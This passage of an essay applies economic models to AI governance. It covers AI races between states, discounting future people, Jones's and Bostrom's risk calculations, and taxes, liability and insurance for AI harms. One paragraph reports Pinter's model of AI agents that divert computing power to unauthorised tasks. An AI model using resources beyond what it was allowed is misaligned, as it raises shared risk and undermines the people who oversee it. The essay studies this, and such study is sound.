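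The eight other countries would gain by paying the two racers to move from their own treaty to the best level. The move costs each racer 32, so the eight would have to pay 64 in all, or 8 each, and each would gain 16. The payment has to satisfy the participation constraint, meaning that each racer must do at least as well by taking part as by staying out. The eight then have their own free-rider problem, since each would prefer the other seven to pay. Paying countries to be careful also gives others a reason to start a programme, or to look as if they might.

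Money is one way for a country outside the race to become a player. Grabisch and colleagues' review lists other ways that researchers have tried in treaty models, including penalties and linking the agreement to another issue, such as trade. In AI, the most obvious issue to link is chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of them.

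But a supplier's interests may differ from those of the other outsiders. In the earlier example of a state that gains 1 by racing, suppose a supplier country holds 1 of the world's stake of 100 and earns 0.2 by selling that state chips. The supplier loses only 0.02 from the race, so it sells. The remaining countries lose 1.9 between them. They could pay the supplier slightly more than 0.18, its net gain from selling, to refuse. This would stop the race if the racing state couldn't buy chips elsewhere.

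A country that the model treats as a passive victim can also enter the race by buying chips, which could break up an agreement to limit AI. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, imagines a treaty between China and the members of NATO that caps the computing power anyone may use to train an AI system. Finke holds that the danger from frontier AI threatens all of humanity and expects the signatories to press other states to join. A state outside the treaty could threaten it by buying enough chips to train a system at the cap. Finke recommends letting members withdraw on four months' notice, because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long.

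A large market is a third source of influence. The European Union's AI Act applies to foreign companies that sell AI systems there, and a company may prefer complying everywhere to building two versions. This protects people outside Europe too, but only from products, since a rule about sales has little effect on a system that a government or company develops and uses at home.

Countries with no money, chips or market to offer may still be able to invoke international law. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that states already have a duty to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. They derive it from the right to life and from the precautionary principle, which holds that scientific uncertainty is no excuse for delay when the harm could be irreversible. In a game model, this duty would limit the risk a state may impose on others, whatever it gains,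 but its effect on behaviour would depend on the consequences of ignoring it. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that no framework yet exists for this threat. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention, the first binding treaty on AI risks, doesn't specifically address extinction.

### Who has a seat

Most countries have taken no part in writing the existing AI rules. In *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the United Nations' High-level Advisory Body on AI looked at seven prominent initiatives outside the UN, including the AI principles of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, and the Bletchley Declaration from the first AI safety summit in 2023. Seven countries were party to all seven initiatives, while 118 countries, about six in ten UN members and mostly in the global South, were party to none.

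In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a 40-member scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance that every member state can take part in. This gives the 118 countries a forum, but neither body can bind anyone. Joining an initiative makes a country a player only if membership lets it change the racers' payoffs.

A forum could still matter by changing what the racing states believe. The model by Roussel and colleagues depends on each state's estimate of the cost of catastrophe, C, and they cite the Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries signed, as evidence that these estimates are rising. In the evenly matched case above, persuading both states to raise their estimates from 1 to 3 would make a mutual pause possible, but each would still have to trust the other to keep it.

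## Adding future people

People born in 2150 have nothing to bargain with today, while a country outside the AI race may still have money, chips or a market. Some institutions try to speak for future people, who cannot make a choice in any game that companies and governments play now. A modeller who includes them usually treats them as counted outsiders, and must then decide how much to discount later losses, how many future people to include, and whether someone who may never be born can lose anything.

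### Marking down later losses

In 1928 the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey worked out what became the standard formula for the discount rate, r:

r = ρ + θ × g

Here g is the yearly growth rate of income, θ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses importance as people get richer, and ρ is pure time preference, the rate at which a loss is discounted only because it comes later. With ρ at 1%, θ at 2 and g at 2%, the discount rate r is 5%, and a loss of $100 a century from now counts as 76 cents today.

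The growth term is easy to defend because, at 2% growth, people in a century will be seven times as rich as we are, so losing $100 will hurt them less. Pure time preference has no comparable justification, and Ramsey called it ethically indefensible.

In the debate over climate policy, the economist Nicholas Stern set ρ at 0.1% and arrived at a discount rate of 1.4%, while William Nordhaus set ρ at 1.5% and arrived at 5.5%. If a decision about AI cost people $1 billion a year forever, starting a century from now, the loss would be worth about $18 billion today at Stern's rate and about $90 million at Nordhaus's. Only 1.4 points of the 4.1-point gap between the two rates come from ρ, and 2.7 come from the growth term.

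Stern's 0.1% stands for the chance that humanity does not survive the year. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) likewise includes a rate of unavoidable extinction in ρ. A model that subtracts the risk of an AI catastrophe elsewhere will count it twice if ρ also includes it.

The growth term should follow the income of the people who bear the loss, which may not rise with the average. If AI cuts a translator's income by 1% a year, her growth term is −2%, so with ρ at 1% her later losses should count for more than her present ones.

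A modeller also should not apply the growth term to deaths while holding the value of a life fixed. In the version that sets θ at 2, *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) values a year of life at 6 years' consumption for an average American today, and at about 50 years' consumption for someone seven times richer. In money, the richer person's year is worth 60 times as much. Discounting that larger sum at 5% a year for a century leaves about 0.4 of the value of a year of life today, close to the 0.37 that ρ alone would give. Nearly all the discounting of deaths therefore comes from pure time preference.

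### How many people, and which ones

Population growth can offset the discount rate ρ. If the population grows by 1% a year and ρ is also 1%, every future year's total welfare counts as much as this year's. The sum over all years is then infinite, so any chance of extinction outweighs any finite gain. A modeller who sets ρ and the growth rate separately may not notice how close they are.

The philosopher Derek Parfit asked in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) whether future people can be harmed at all. Suppose average welfare in 2150 would be 50 after hasty AI development and 60 after careful development. Over more than a century, the choice also changes who meets whom and when they have children, so different people would be alive in 2150 in each case. Someone living under the hasty policy cannot complain that it made her worse off, since she would not exist without it. Parfit called this the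 non-identity problem.

On a person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone in particular. The total view ranks outcomes by the total welfare of everyone who ever lives. On an intermediate view, if the same number of people would live either way, an outcome is worse when those who live are worse off than those who would have lived instead.

| View | Everyone dies next year | The people of 2150 have 50 instead of 60 |
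|---|---|---|
| Strict person-affecting view | Counts what people now alive lose | No loss |
| Intermediate view, for equal numbers | Settles only what people now alive lose | A loss of 10 per person |
| Total view | Also counts every later life that does not happen | A loss of 10 per person |

Many people find the strict view hard to accept in the right-hand column, because it permits leaving any future people badly off as long as their lives are worth living. A difficulty for the total view is that it ranks 700 billion people with a welfare of 1 above 10 billion people with a welfare of 60, a result Parfit called the repugnant conclusion.

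### Jones's spending calculation

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, applies these choices to spending on safety. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent loss. In the model, people spend part of their income on reducing that risk for a period, ten years in the baseline. At the end, the catastrophe either happens or does not. The best amount is the one at which the last dollar spent reduces risk by exactly a dollar's worth. Jones rearranges this condition as

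s ÷ (1 − s) = η × δ × v

where s is the share of income spent, η is the percentage by which risk falls when spending rises by 1%, δ is the risk, and v is the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, and consumption per person is about $56,000, so v is about 180. With η at 0.01 and δ at 1%, the right-hand side is 0.018, so people should spend about 1.8% of income.

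In the less cautious baseline, extinction risk is 1% without spending, and spending can remove at most half of it. Each year's worth of GDP, the country's total income, spent on reducing the risk halves the removable part that remains. People now alive will be ten years older when the risk arrives, so v falls to 135, and a discount of 1% a year reduces it to about 122. Jones finds that people should spend 15.8% of GDP each year even if they care only about those now alive.

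To include future people, Jones adds a population as large as today's and values each newborn's life at 360 years of consumption, twice the value for a 40-year-old. This raises the optimal level of spending to 29.5%. Jones also runs 10 million simulations, drawing the risk (from 0% to 2%), the effectiveness of spending, the value of life and the length of the period at random from wide ranges.

| | Only people now alive count | A future population of equal size also counts |
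|---|---|---|
| Best yearly spending in the baseline | 15.8% of GDP | 29.5% of GDP |
| Extinction risk that remains | 0.67% | 0.56% |
| Mean best spending across simulations | 8.1% of GDP | 18.4% of GDP |
| Simulations in which spending nothing is best | 33.1% | 15.0% |
| Simulations in which at least 1% of GDP is best | 65.1% | 84.2% |

In two-thirds of the simulations, the interests of the living alone justify some spending. Including future people justifies some spending in another 18% of simulations, where the risk is low or spending does little to reduce it. Raising the maximum possible risk from 2% to 10% has a similar effect without counting any future people. It raises mean spending to 20.7% and cuts the share of simulations with no spending to 12.8%.

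The percentages look too high, because the calculation seems to mix units by comparing ten years of spending with a value of life measured in single years of consumption. Spending 15.8% of consumption for ten years costs each person about $88,000. It lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life.

If we measure both in years, the first dollar of spending in the baseline brings the living 42 cents of benefit, so spending nothing is best for them. Adding the future population raises the benefit to $1.55, and the best spending is then about 5% of GDP. Counting only the living, spending is worthwhile once the initial risk is above about 2.4%. Jones cites a survey in which the median AI researcher put the risk at 5% or 10%, depending on the question. At 5%, the best spending for the living alone is about 8% of GDP. They therefore still have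 enough reason to spend, but this conclusion depends more on the size of the risk than the published figures suggest.

These are a planner's calculations, and a player in a race counts much less of the benefit. Suppose the baseline applied to the whole world and one state bore 4% of the loss. Even if that state counted its own future citizens, the first dollar it spent would return about 6 cents to it, because it would still ignore people in other countries.

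### How much risk growth can justify

In an earlier paper, Jones asks how much extinction risk people should accept in return for faster growth. Suppose AI raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a 1% chance of extinction each year people use it. A year of life is worth 6 years' consumption, so the yearly risk is equivalent to losing 6% of consumption, and the growth makes another year of use worthwhile. As people grow richer, they value life more highly relative to money. They should stop using the AI when a year of life is worth 10 years' consumption, because the risk then cancels out the gain from growth.

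How soon that happens depends on θ. If θ is 1, an extra dollar loses importance slowly, and people should continue for 40 years, until they are 55 times as rich and have run a one-in-three risk of extinction. If θ is 2, they should stop after 4.5 years, when consumption is 57% higher and the cumulative risk is 4%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead, the cost is 12% from the start, and they should not begin.

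The number of people and ρ both cancel out of this calculation because everyone shares the growth and the danger in the same proportion. Adding future people makes both sides larger by the same factor, so the best choice doesn't change.

Jones then considers a risk that people run once, when they adopt AI. The table gives the highest risk worth taking when θ is 2.

| What AI brings if it does not destroy humanity | Lifespans unchanged | Death rate halved |
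|---|---|---|
| Growth of 10% a year instead of 2% | 4.9% | 29.0% |
| Unlimited consumption at once | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| Unlimited consumption, with the future counting for more | 3.1% | 91.2% |

Unlimited wealth barely raises the acceptable risk because, when θ is 2, it increases the value of a year of life only from 6 to 7. Halving the death rate, however, doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. Extra years of life do not lose value the way extra consumption does, so people can reasonably risk more for them.

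In the last row, giving the future more weight lowers the acceptable risk if lifespans stay the same and raises it sharply if they lengthen. Jones sets ρ minus the birth rate at −0.45%. Adding the death rate gives an effective discount rate of 0.55% without AI and 0.05% with it. At those rates, a steady benefit that lasts forever is worth about 180 years of that benefit without AI and 2,000 years with it. A planner would therefore accept a risk of about 91% to move from the first to the second.

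Much of that gain comes from extra people. The birth rate stays fixed in the model, so a lower death rate makes the population grow faster forever, and a strict person-affecting view would not count that growth as a benefit. Jones shows that even if the number of births each year is constant, doubling the length of life would justify a risk of up to 50%. Both results treat a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Jones acknowledges that many people disagree, and their view would lower the acceptable risk.

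### Passing quickly through a dangerous period

Future people also lose out if delay postpones a better world. In *Astronomical Waste*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that this loss is extremely large, but that someone who wants to maximise total welfare should still put safety before speed. If a good future would last a billion years, a year's delay loses a billionth of it, so cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of ten million years.

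That arithmetic assumes that humanity survives for a very long time once it has escaped the present danger. Harris (2023) summarises a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad disputing that lowering the risk has such enormous value. Suppose instead that the danger never goes away, and the risk of extinction is 20% in every century. Humanity can then expect to survive four more centuries, and removing this century's risk entirely adds one more. If the risk were 1% per century, removing this century's share would also add one, raising the expectation from 99 to 100.

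Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a reason to expect the danger to fall. As people get richer, they value their lives more and an extra dollar less, so they are willing to give up more consumption for safety. Under the best policy, risk first rises with technology and then falls. If θ is above 1, the risk falls fast enough to leave humanity a chance of surviving indefinitely.

Faster progress can make survival more likely if technology has to pass through a dangerous stage. Suppose the stage lasts 50 years and carries a 0.5% risk of catastrophe each year. Humanity then has about a 78% chance of surviving it. Moving through the stage twice as fast, at the same yearly risk, raises that chance to about 88%. Stopping progress during the stage is the worst choice, because a constant yearly risk eventually makes a catastrophe certain.

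Trammell and Aschenbrenner's own example gives a smaller effect. With a present risk of 0.1% a year and a 65% chance of long-term survival, jumping ten years ahead raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. In the abstract of a newer version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the risk-minimising growth rate is typically positive and may be high.

The argument works for state risk, which builds up with the time people spend at a given level of technology, as with a stockpile of nuclear weapons. Transition risk comes from moving to a new level. If each of 50 new technologies carries a 0.5% risk when people first try it, the total risk is the same whether people try them all over 50 years or 25. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that moving faster can either raise or lower transition risk.

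AI probably involves both state risk and transition risk. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) describes a scenario in which the chance of catastrophe is 75% and state risk accounts for half of the cumulative danger. Humanity therefore has a 50% chance of surviving each risk, or 25% for both. Halving the speed of progress lowers the chance of surviving the state risk to 25%, and overall survival to 12.5%. But slower progress also gives safety researchers more time. In this simplified calculation, slowing down improves the odds of survival if their extra knowledge cuts both dangers by more than a third.

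Trammell and Aschenbrenner also assume a single planner who chooses the best policy. They warn that bad enough policy could reverse their result, and that the result is no argument against regulating risky technologies. A commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum discussion of the 2019 draft, argues that rivalry can keep risk high because fear of conquest can drive countries to build dangerous weapons however rich they become. That fear is why both states race in the Preemption world of Roussel and colleagues. In another discussion, *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, a commenter suggests spending a larger share of income on safety at the same rate of growth, which would lower the peak risk instead of getting past it faster.

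### The interests of people now alive

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, takes a person-affecting view and asks when people now alive should want superintelligence. They have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom assumes that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching now lengthens the average life if

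(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

where x is the chance that the launch kills everyone. The condition holds for any x below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

We can add future people to this calculation, assuming each would live 80 years without superintelligence. The table shows the highest acceptable risk when the choice is between launching now and never launching.

| Future populations as large as today's | Superintelligence lengthens only the lives of people now alive | It lengthens everyone's life |
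|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97% | 97% |
| 1 | 92% | 96% |
| 10 | 62% | 95% |
| 100 | 14% | 94% |

Counting future people is a strong reason for caution if they have lives to lose and nothing to gain, but it changes little if they gain as much as the living do. The right-hand column, however, assumes that superintelligence must come now or never. If people can launch it later, future people will gain from it either way, and they benefit from the lower risk.

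Suppose waiting ten years cuts the risk from 20% to 10%, and a fifth of the people now alive die in the meantime. A living person has an 80% chance of reaching the long life if the launch is now and a 72% chance if it is later, so launching now is better for the living. If we also count one future population of the same size, whose chances are 80% and 90%, the totals are 1.60 for launching now and 1.62 for waiting, so waiting becomes slightly better.

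Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* also allows for delay. In its model, if the initial risk is 20% and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, people alive today should wait about eight months. If the initial risk is 50%, they should wait 9.4 years. A discount rate of 3% lengthens these delays to 2.6 and 11.3 years, because most of the benefit of launching is extra life centuries away, while the danger is immediate. If superintelligence would also make life much better at once, a higher discount rate can favour an earlier launch.

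Averaging over everyone alive hides a conflict between their interests. Old, ill and poor people have less to lose and less time to wait, so Bostrom expects their interests to favour an earlier launch than the interests of healthy young people do. Giving extra weight to the worst off therefore tends to make the best launch date earlier.

A company's leaders may be willing to take more risk than either group. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* concludes that selfish actors who value their own survival should take bigger risks than would be right for humanity. Better safety techniques may then fail to reduce the danger, because a leader who would launch at a 20% risk may launch sooner once the techniques bring the risk down to that level.

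Bostrom's paper drew sharp criticism. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls arguing for faster AI development "abhorrent" in present circumstances. A commenter on the forum version objected that the calculation leaves out almost all the moral and practical problems and has almost no relevance for policy. Bostrom replied that the person-affecting stance may be only one component of a fuller view and that its implications are still worth knowing. His paper also warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good, for example by driving development to less careful countries.

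### Whether concern for the future adds much

Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that far more government spending on catastrophic risk is justified even without counting future generations. Combining published estimates of the risks from AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war, they estimate a 17% chance over a century of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people. That is about 1.85% per decade, which gives an American alive today roughly a 1% chance of dying in one within ten years. At $10 million a life, cutting that chance by a tenth would be worth $10,000 to each American, or about $3.4 trillion in total.

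Shulman and Thornley also think the best-known argument from future generations would justify too much. If extinction would prevent 1,000 future populations as large as today's, reducing its probability by 0.1 percentage points would be worth as much as the lives of everyone now alive. A government that followed this reasoning could demand extreme sacrifices that its citizens would not accept. Shulman and Thornley expect policy based on ordinary cost-benefit analysis to reduce existential risk by almost as much as policy based on concern for the far future. Jones's published baseline fits that expectation, since spending for the living alone removes about three-quarters of the risk that spending for both living and future people would remove.

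Defenders of concern for the long term reply that valuing people equally regardless of when they live does not have to require such sacrifices. Most people who value foreigners and compatriots equally still accept limits on what a government may take from its citizens to help foreigners, and the same limits could apply across time. Thornley answers that a government cannot use this view to work out how much risk reduction each billion dollars must buy, whereas it can use cost-benefit analysis to do so.

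Some spending mainly helps future people. Shulman and Thornley's example is a refuge from which survivors could rebuild civilisation, which would save few people now alive. They think governments should fund such projects to the extent that present citizens are willing to pay for them out of concern for later generations. Advocates of the long-term view would then try to increase that willingness.

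Their argument also depends on the catastrophe killing people who are alive when the government decides. If an AI policy leaves the living unharmed but costs people $1 billion a year starting a century later, an analysis limited to the living will show no loss.

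## Making developers bear the losses of others

Companies A and B will slow down only if the hospital's loss, or a substitute for it, enters their payoffs. Taxes, private bargains, liability and insurance can all do this. The examples here assume that somebody can estimate the harm. The next section discusses the problem of getting that estimate from the people who suffer it.

### Taxing the harm

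A Pigouvian tax charges whoever causes an external cost an amount equal to that cost. Each hasty release costs the hospital 5, so the government charges the company responsible 5. If B is careful, A now gets 3 by hurrying and 4 by being careful. If B is hasty, A gets 1 by hurrying and 2 by being careful. Both companies therefore choose care, and neither pays any tax.

A tax equal to the bystander's loss can also be too low. Suppose the hospital loses only 3 per hasty release. Care by both companies is still best overall, with a total of 8 compared with 6 if both hurry. But under a tax of 3, A gets 5 by hurrying when B is careful and 3 when B is hasty, which is more than the 4 and 2 it gets by being careful. Both companies therefore hurry and pay the tax. The tax is too low because A's haste also takes 2 from B, which brings the total loss to others to 5.

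Faivre and Cen list three reasons to tax AI: to discourage harmful activity, to distribute AI's costs and gains, and to pay for oversight. A tax can serve one of these purposes without serving the others. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a one-time tax on large AI companies, based on their stock, to start a public investment fund. The bill would spread the gains, but it would give companies no reason to test for longer, because the tax is charged only once and doesn't depend on how they develop AI.

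Virginia's lawmakers have approved a tax on the electricity that data centres use, which rewards companies for using less power. A tax on the capacity they reserve would instead reward steadier demand, and would do more for neighbours who might otherwise pay for unused power lines. Neither tax would protect a hospital from criminals. Faivre and Cen also warn that companies may move their computing to places with lower taxes, which would move some of the harm to other people.

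### Letting the parties bargain

In 1960 the economist Ronald Coase argued that the people involved can settle an external cost themselves if bargaining is easy and everyone knows who holds which rights. Suppose A and B have the right to hurry. A gains 4 from haste and the hospital loses 5, so the hospital can pay A 4.5 to be careful, and both come out ahead. It can make the same deal with B. If the hospital has the right to refuse, neither company gains enough from haste to buy its consent. Both are careful in either case, but the hospital has to pay 9 for its safety only if the companies have the right to hurry.

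The bargain becomes much harder if many people share the loss. Suppose A's haste costs a million people $500 each, or $500 million in total. A wants at least $400 million to be careful, so a deal can save each person at most $100. If learning of the danger, agreeing on a price and collecting the money costs more than $100 per person, there will be no deal. Each person would also prefer the others to pay.

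Some parties cannot bargain at any price. Services Australia did not know of the danger, so it could not have paid OpenAI to isolate its agent. Unborn people cannot sign a contract. The absence of a deal is therefore not evidence that the harm is small.

### Liability and the firm that cannot pay

Liability requires whoever caused a harm to compensate the victim afterwards. Nobody has to bargain in advance, and a court can assess the actual loss instead of a forecast. A developer that expects to pay for all the harm it does will weigh that harm as if it were its own loss.

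But a firm can lose no more than its assets. Suppose a release has a 1% chance of causing $100 million of harm and the developer has $10 million in assets. The expected harm is $1 million, but the developer expects to pay only $100,000, so it acts as if the harm were $10 million. Lawyers and economists call this the judgment-proof problem, which Steven Shavell formalized in 1986. The problem distorts some precautions more than others.

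| Precaution | Reduction in expected harm | Saving for the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the risk entirely | $1,000,000 | $100,000 |
| Halve the chance of an accident | $500,000 | $50,000 |
| Cut the harm from $100 million to $20 million | $800,000 | $0 |

The developer has some reason to make accidents rarer but none to make a large accident smaller, because it loses everything either way. Raising the damages that courts award would not help.

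*Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) finds the problem particularly acute for AI legal services, which young companies with little money often provide. It adds that users struggle to prove what caused their loss and to pay for a lawsuit. If only one victim in four succeeds in court, a firm will expect to pay for only a quarter of the harm. Courts could multiply awards by four to make up for this, but larger awards exhaust a firm's assets sooner. For a harm of $8 million, the award would be $32 million, but the developer could pay only $10 million.

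### When a customer does the harm

Often a customer, rather than the developer, injures the third party. Hay and Spier (2005), in *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others*, study this problem with guns as the main example. They find that customers alone should be liable if they can pay for the harm they do. Customers will then take care and pay extra for a safer product, which gives the manufacturer a reason to make one. If customers cannot pay in full, the best rule in the basic model makes them pay what they can and the manufacturer pay the rest. Customers still take too little care, but the manufacturer designs a safer product and the price reflects the harm.

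The rule can backfire when customers differ. Suppose 100 people use an AI agent that costs nothing to supply. Sixty value it at 5 each and thirty at 20. The other ten value it at 30 but use it carelessly, and each does 60 of harm to strangers and has no money to pay for it. Without liability, the users gain 1,200 and the strangers lose 600, for a net gain of 600. If the developer must pay for the harm, it has to charge each user 6. The sixty leave, so the charge rises to 15, which the remaining forty will pay. Those forty value the agent at 900 in total and the harm is still 600, so the net gain falls to 300.

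The strangers at least receive compensation, and the result changes if the developer can prevent the harm. If a safeguard costing 1 per user stopped the careless users from hurting anyone, a liable developer would install it and the total would be 1,100. Without liability it would have no reason to, because its customers lose nothing when strangers get hurt. Liability for customers' misuse is therefore most useful where the developer has some control over that misuse and, as Hay and Spier assume, can pay.

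How liability is divided between a model provider and the firms that build on its model may matter little. In the main version of Tsoy's model, only the downstream firms bear the cost of accidents, and Tsoy reports a similar outcome when the provider is also liable. Suppose a travel agency gains 30 from a chatbot that leads to 10 in claims, and the agency and the provider split the net gain evenly. If the agency pays the claims, the provider's fee is 10 and each ends up with 10. If the provider pays half the claims, the fee rises to 15 and each still ends up with 10. Safety training that cut the claims to 6 would save 4, but the provider would gain only 2 in either case.

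Raising the total that firms must pay for losses does change their behaviour. Tsoy finds that higher fines for accidents increase safety spending and reduce profits. How firms split that total can also affect work done after the fee is set. An agency that trains the chatbot further at that stage would put less work into it if the provider had already agreed to cover half the claims.

### Charging before the harm or after it

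If a developer may be unable to pay for harm after it happens, the government could charge it beforehand. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) compares taxes charged before and after harm in a model with one developer and many households. The developer decides how far to go beyond existing systems, and going further makes the harm to others more uncertain. It can try the system on a small group first or sell it to everyone at once, and it can withdraw the system later.

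The developer suffers the same harm as any other person, but is only one of the many people harmed. Suppose there are 99 households and the system is worth 10 to each user. A planner would release it without a trial only if each extra user is expected to harm each person by less than 0.1. The developer would do so if that harm were anything up to 10, so the two disagree whenever it is between 0.1 and 10.

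A tax charged after the harm occurs, and equal to it, corrects this if the developer can pay in full. Suppose the developer with $10 million in assets would earn $500,000 from the release. It expects to pay only $100,000 under that tax, so it goes ahead. A $1 million tax charged in advance, equal to the expected harm, stops the release. But in 99 cases out of 100, a developer that paid it would be paying for harm that never happened, and Guerreiro and colleagues expect this to make the tax difficult to enforce.

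Disagreement about the risk causes a further problem. If a developer thinks the chance of harm is 0.2%, it expects a tax charged after the harm to cost it $200,000 on average, even if it could pay the full amount, so it releases the system. A tax charged in advance can use the regulator's estimate instead. Guerreiro and colleagues show that even this tax isn't exact, because the developer also underestimates its own share of the harm. The exact tax would be higher for optimistic developers, so every developer would claim to be pessimistic. Guerreiro and colleagues conclude that such taxes are unworkable.

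That claim seems too strong for a tax charged in advance. If 100 people share an expected harm of $1 million equally, the developer's own share is $10,000, but it believes its share is $2,000. The correction that depends on its private beliefs is then $8,000, on a tax of about $1 million. A tax charged after the event needs a correction of about $800,000, because the developer underestimates the whole $1 million, but the paper's formula includes only the smaller amount. The harder task for a tax in advance is estimating the harm from a system nobody has used.

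Guerreiro and colleagues prefer compulsory trials followed by approval, as for medicines. This leads to the right decision about each finished system, but not about which systems to build. A developer keeps the revenue from an approved system while others bear the remaining harm, so it tends to build something riskier than a planner would choose. A regulator's threat to reject every design except the best one would not be credible, because the developer knows that rejecting a useful system once it exists would make people worse off.

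*Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) is more favourable to liability. In its model, firms choose between two versions of a technology, and nobody can tell whether a version is harmful until firms use it. Liability does better than a Pigouvian tax because it also makes firms consider harm that nobody has confirmed yet. The advantage shrinks if firms cannot pay damages or do not believe in the danger.

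### Compulsory insurance

Insurance can make a firm pay now for losses it would otherwise never pay. Full cover for a 1% chance of $100 million of harm costs about $1 million. A firm with $10 million would not buy it voluntarily, because the firm can lose no more than it has, so cover saves it only $100,000 in expected damages. If the law requires cover, a $300,000 precaution that halves the risk is worth taking because it saves the firm $500,000 in premiums. The insurer then estimates the risk instead of a regulator, and loses its own money if the estimate is too low.

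Insurance encourages a firm to take a precaution only if the insurer can check that the firm has taken it. Otherwise the premium stays the same, and the firm has even less reason to be careful than it would without insurance, because the insurer will pay. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes some insurers that have enforced safety codes and paid for safety research, and others that have underpriced risks to win customers or encouraged box-ticking.

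Trout recommends a narrow insurance requirement for the leading AI developers, covering catastrophes, which ordinary policies usually exclude. A specialised insurer, ideally owned jointly by the developers, would provide the cover, and a developer could not meet the requirement by insuring itself through its own subsidiary. Trout works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which did not fund the research. An insurer's assets are also limited, so if a catastrophe could cost more than the insurer has, the excess is again left out of the calculation, and after human extinction nobody would be left to make a claim.

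### One rule for every sector

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, consider how quickly an economy should adopt a technology that improves faster than the old one but may prove disastrous. If disaster strikes, some sectors will be unable to switch back. Each year without a disaster makes one less likely, so waiting has value. A planner would let the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage switch first.

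Firms make the same calculation but count only the damage that falls on them, so they switch too early. In the paper's illustration, the disaster has a 20% chance at the start and would cost between one and five times a sector's output. The firm bears only the square root of that multiple, so it counts damage of four times output as two. If the new technology improves by 2.6% a year and the old one by 2%, the paper's formulas imply that after 30 years without a disaster about 29% of sectors should have switched, but about 92% would have.

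A separate tax for each sector can correct this, but a single tax usually cannot. An example with invented numbers shows why.

| Sector | Gain from switching | Expected loss to the firm | Expected loss to others | Net result for everyone | Tax at which it stops switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social media | 5 | 1 | 7 | −3 | 4 |
| Factories | 5 | 3 | 1 | +1 | 2 |

The factories should switch and the social media companies should wait. With a single tax below 2, both switch, and above 4, neither does. Between 2 and 4, only the social media companies switch, which is the worst result. Taxes of 7 on social media and 1 on factories would lead only the factories to switch. Acemoglu and Lensman prove that a single tax can work in general only if the sectors that do the most damage are also the ones whose firms bear the most of it.

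When regulators cannot set a tax for each sector, the paper suggests a "regulatory sandbox", in which the less dangerous sectors choose when to adopt the technology and the others must wait until a set date. This is better than no rule, and combining it with a single tax is generally better than either alone. But the case for waiting depends on learning about the danger as time passes. If only use reveals harm, as Gans assumes, keeping a sector out also prevents the regulator from learning whether the ban is necessary.

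*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models firms whose AI agents may divert computing power to unauthorised tasks, which raises the chance of a loss that everyone shares. Market prices restrain the agents somewhat, because the agents care partly about profit and useful work becomes more valuable as it gets scarcer. But investors ignore their own effect on the shared risk, so in the one-sector version a small coordinated cut in AI capacity makes people better off. A tax on one sector can also affect the risk from another.

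With two sectors, a small charge on one raises welfare and the same charge on the other lowers it. In Pinter's example, more AI in the consumer-device sector makes software relatively scarce and expensive, so the software agents do more useful work and diversion across the whole economy falls. A regulator who looked only at the device sector, where diversion rises, would want to discourage this investment in AI.

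### What each approach requires

For each approach, the table lists what someone must know for it to work, whom it still leaves exposed, and what a regulator might notice if it is failing.

| Approach | What someone must know | Whom it still misses | Signs of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax | The harm from each taxed act | Victims of the remaining harm, unless the government passes the money on | Companies pay and carry on, or move elsewhere |
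| Bargaining | Who will lose, and who holds the right | Scattered, unaware and unborn people | No deals, even where the harm is large |
| Liability | Who caused the loss, and how large it was | People who cannot prove their case, or whose losses exceed the firm's assets | Bankrupt firms with unpaid claims |
| Trials and approval | Whether the benefits exceed everyone's losses | People in other countries, if the regulator counts only its own | Developers submit riskier and riskier designs |
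| Insurance | The size of the risk, and what precautions the client takes | Victims of excluded events or of losses above the limit | Premiums ignore a client's safety record |
| Rules by sector | Which sectors do the most damage to others | People harmed by a sector that the regulator wrongly thought safe | The most harmful sectors adopt first |

### Bills on developers' liability

Several American bills would make it easier to hold developers responsible. In *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025), Senator Josh Hawley's office presents the AI LEAD Act as a way for parents and other consumers to sue when AI products harm them or their children. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act*, developers would be liable for defective design and failure to warn.

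The bill also deals with developers that cannot pay. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025), a law firm's summary, a company that uses somebody else's AI system can ask a court to drop it from the case if the developer is available and solvent. The developer therefore pays first, and the company using the system may remain liable if the developer has no money. Under Hay and Spier's rule, the user instead pays first and the maker covers the shortfall. Both rules give the victim a second party to pursue.

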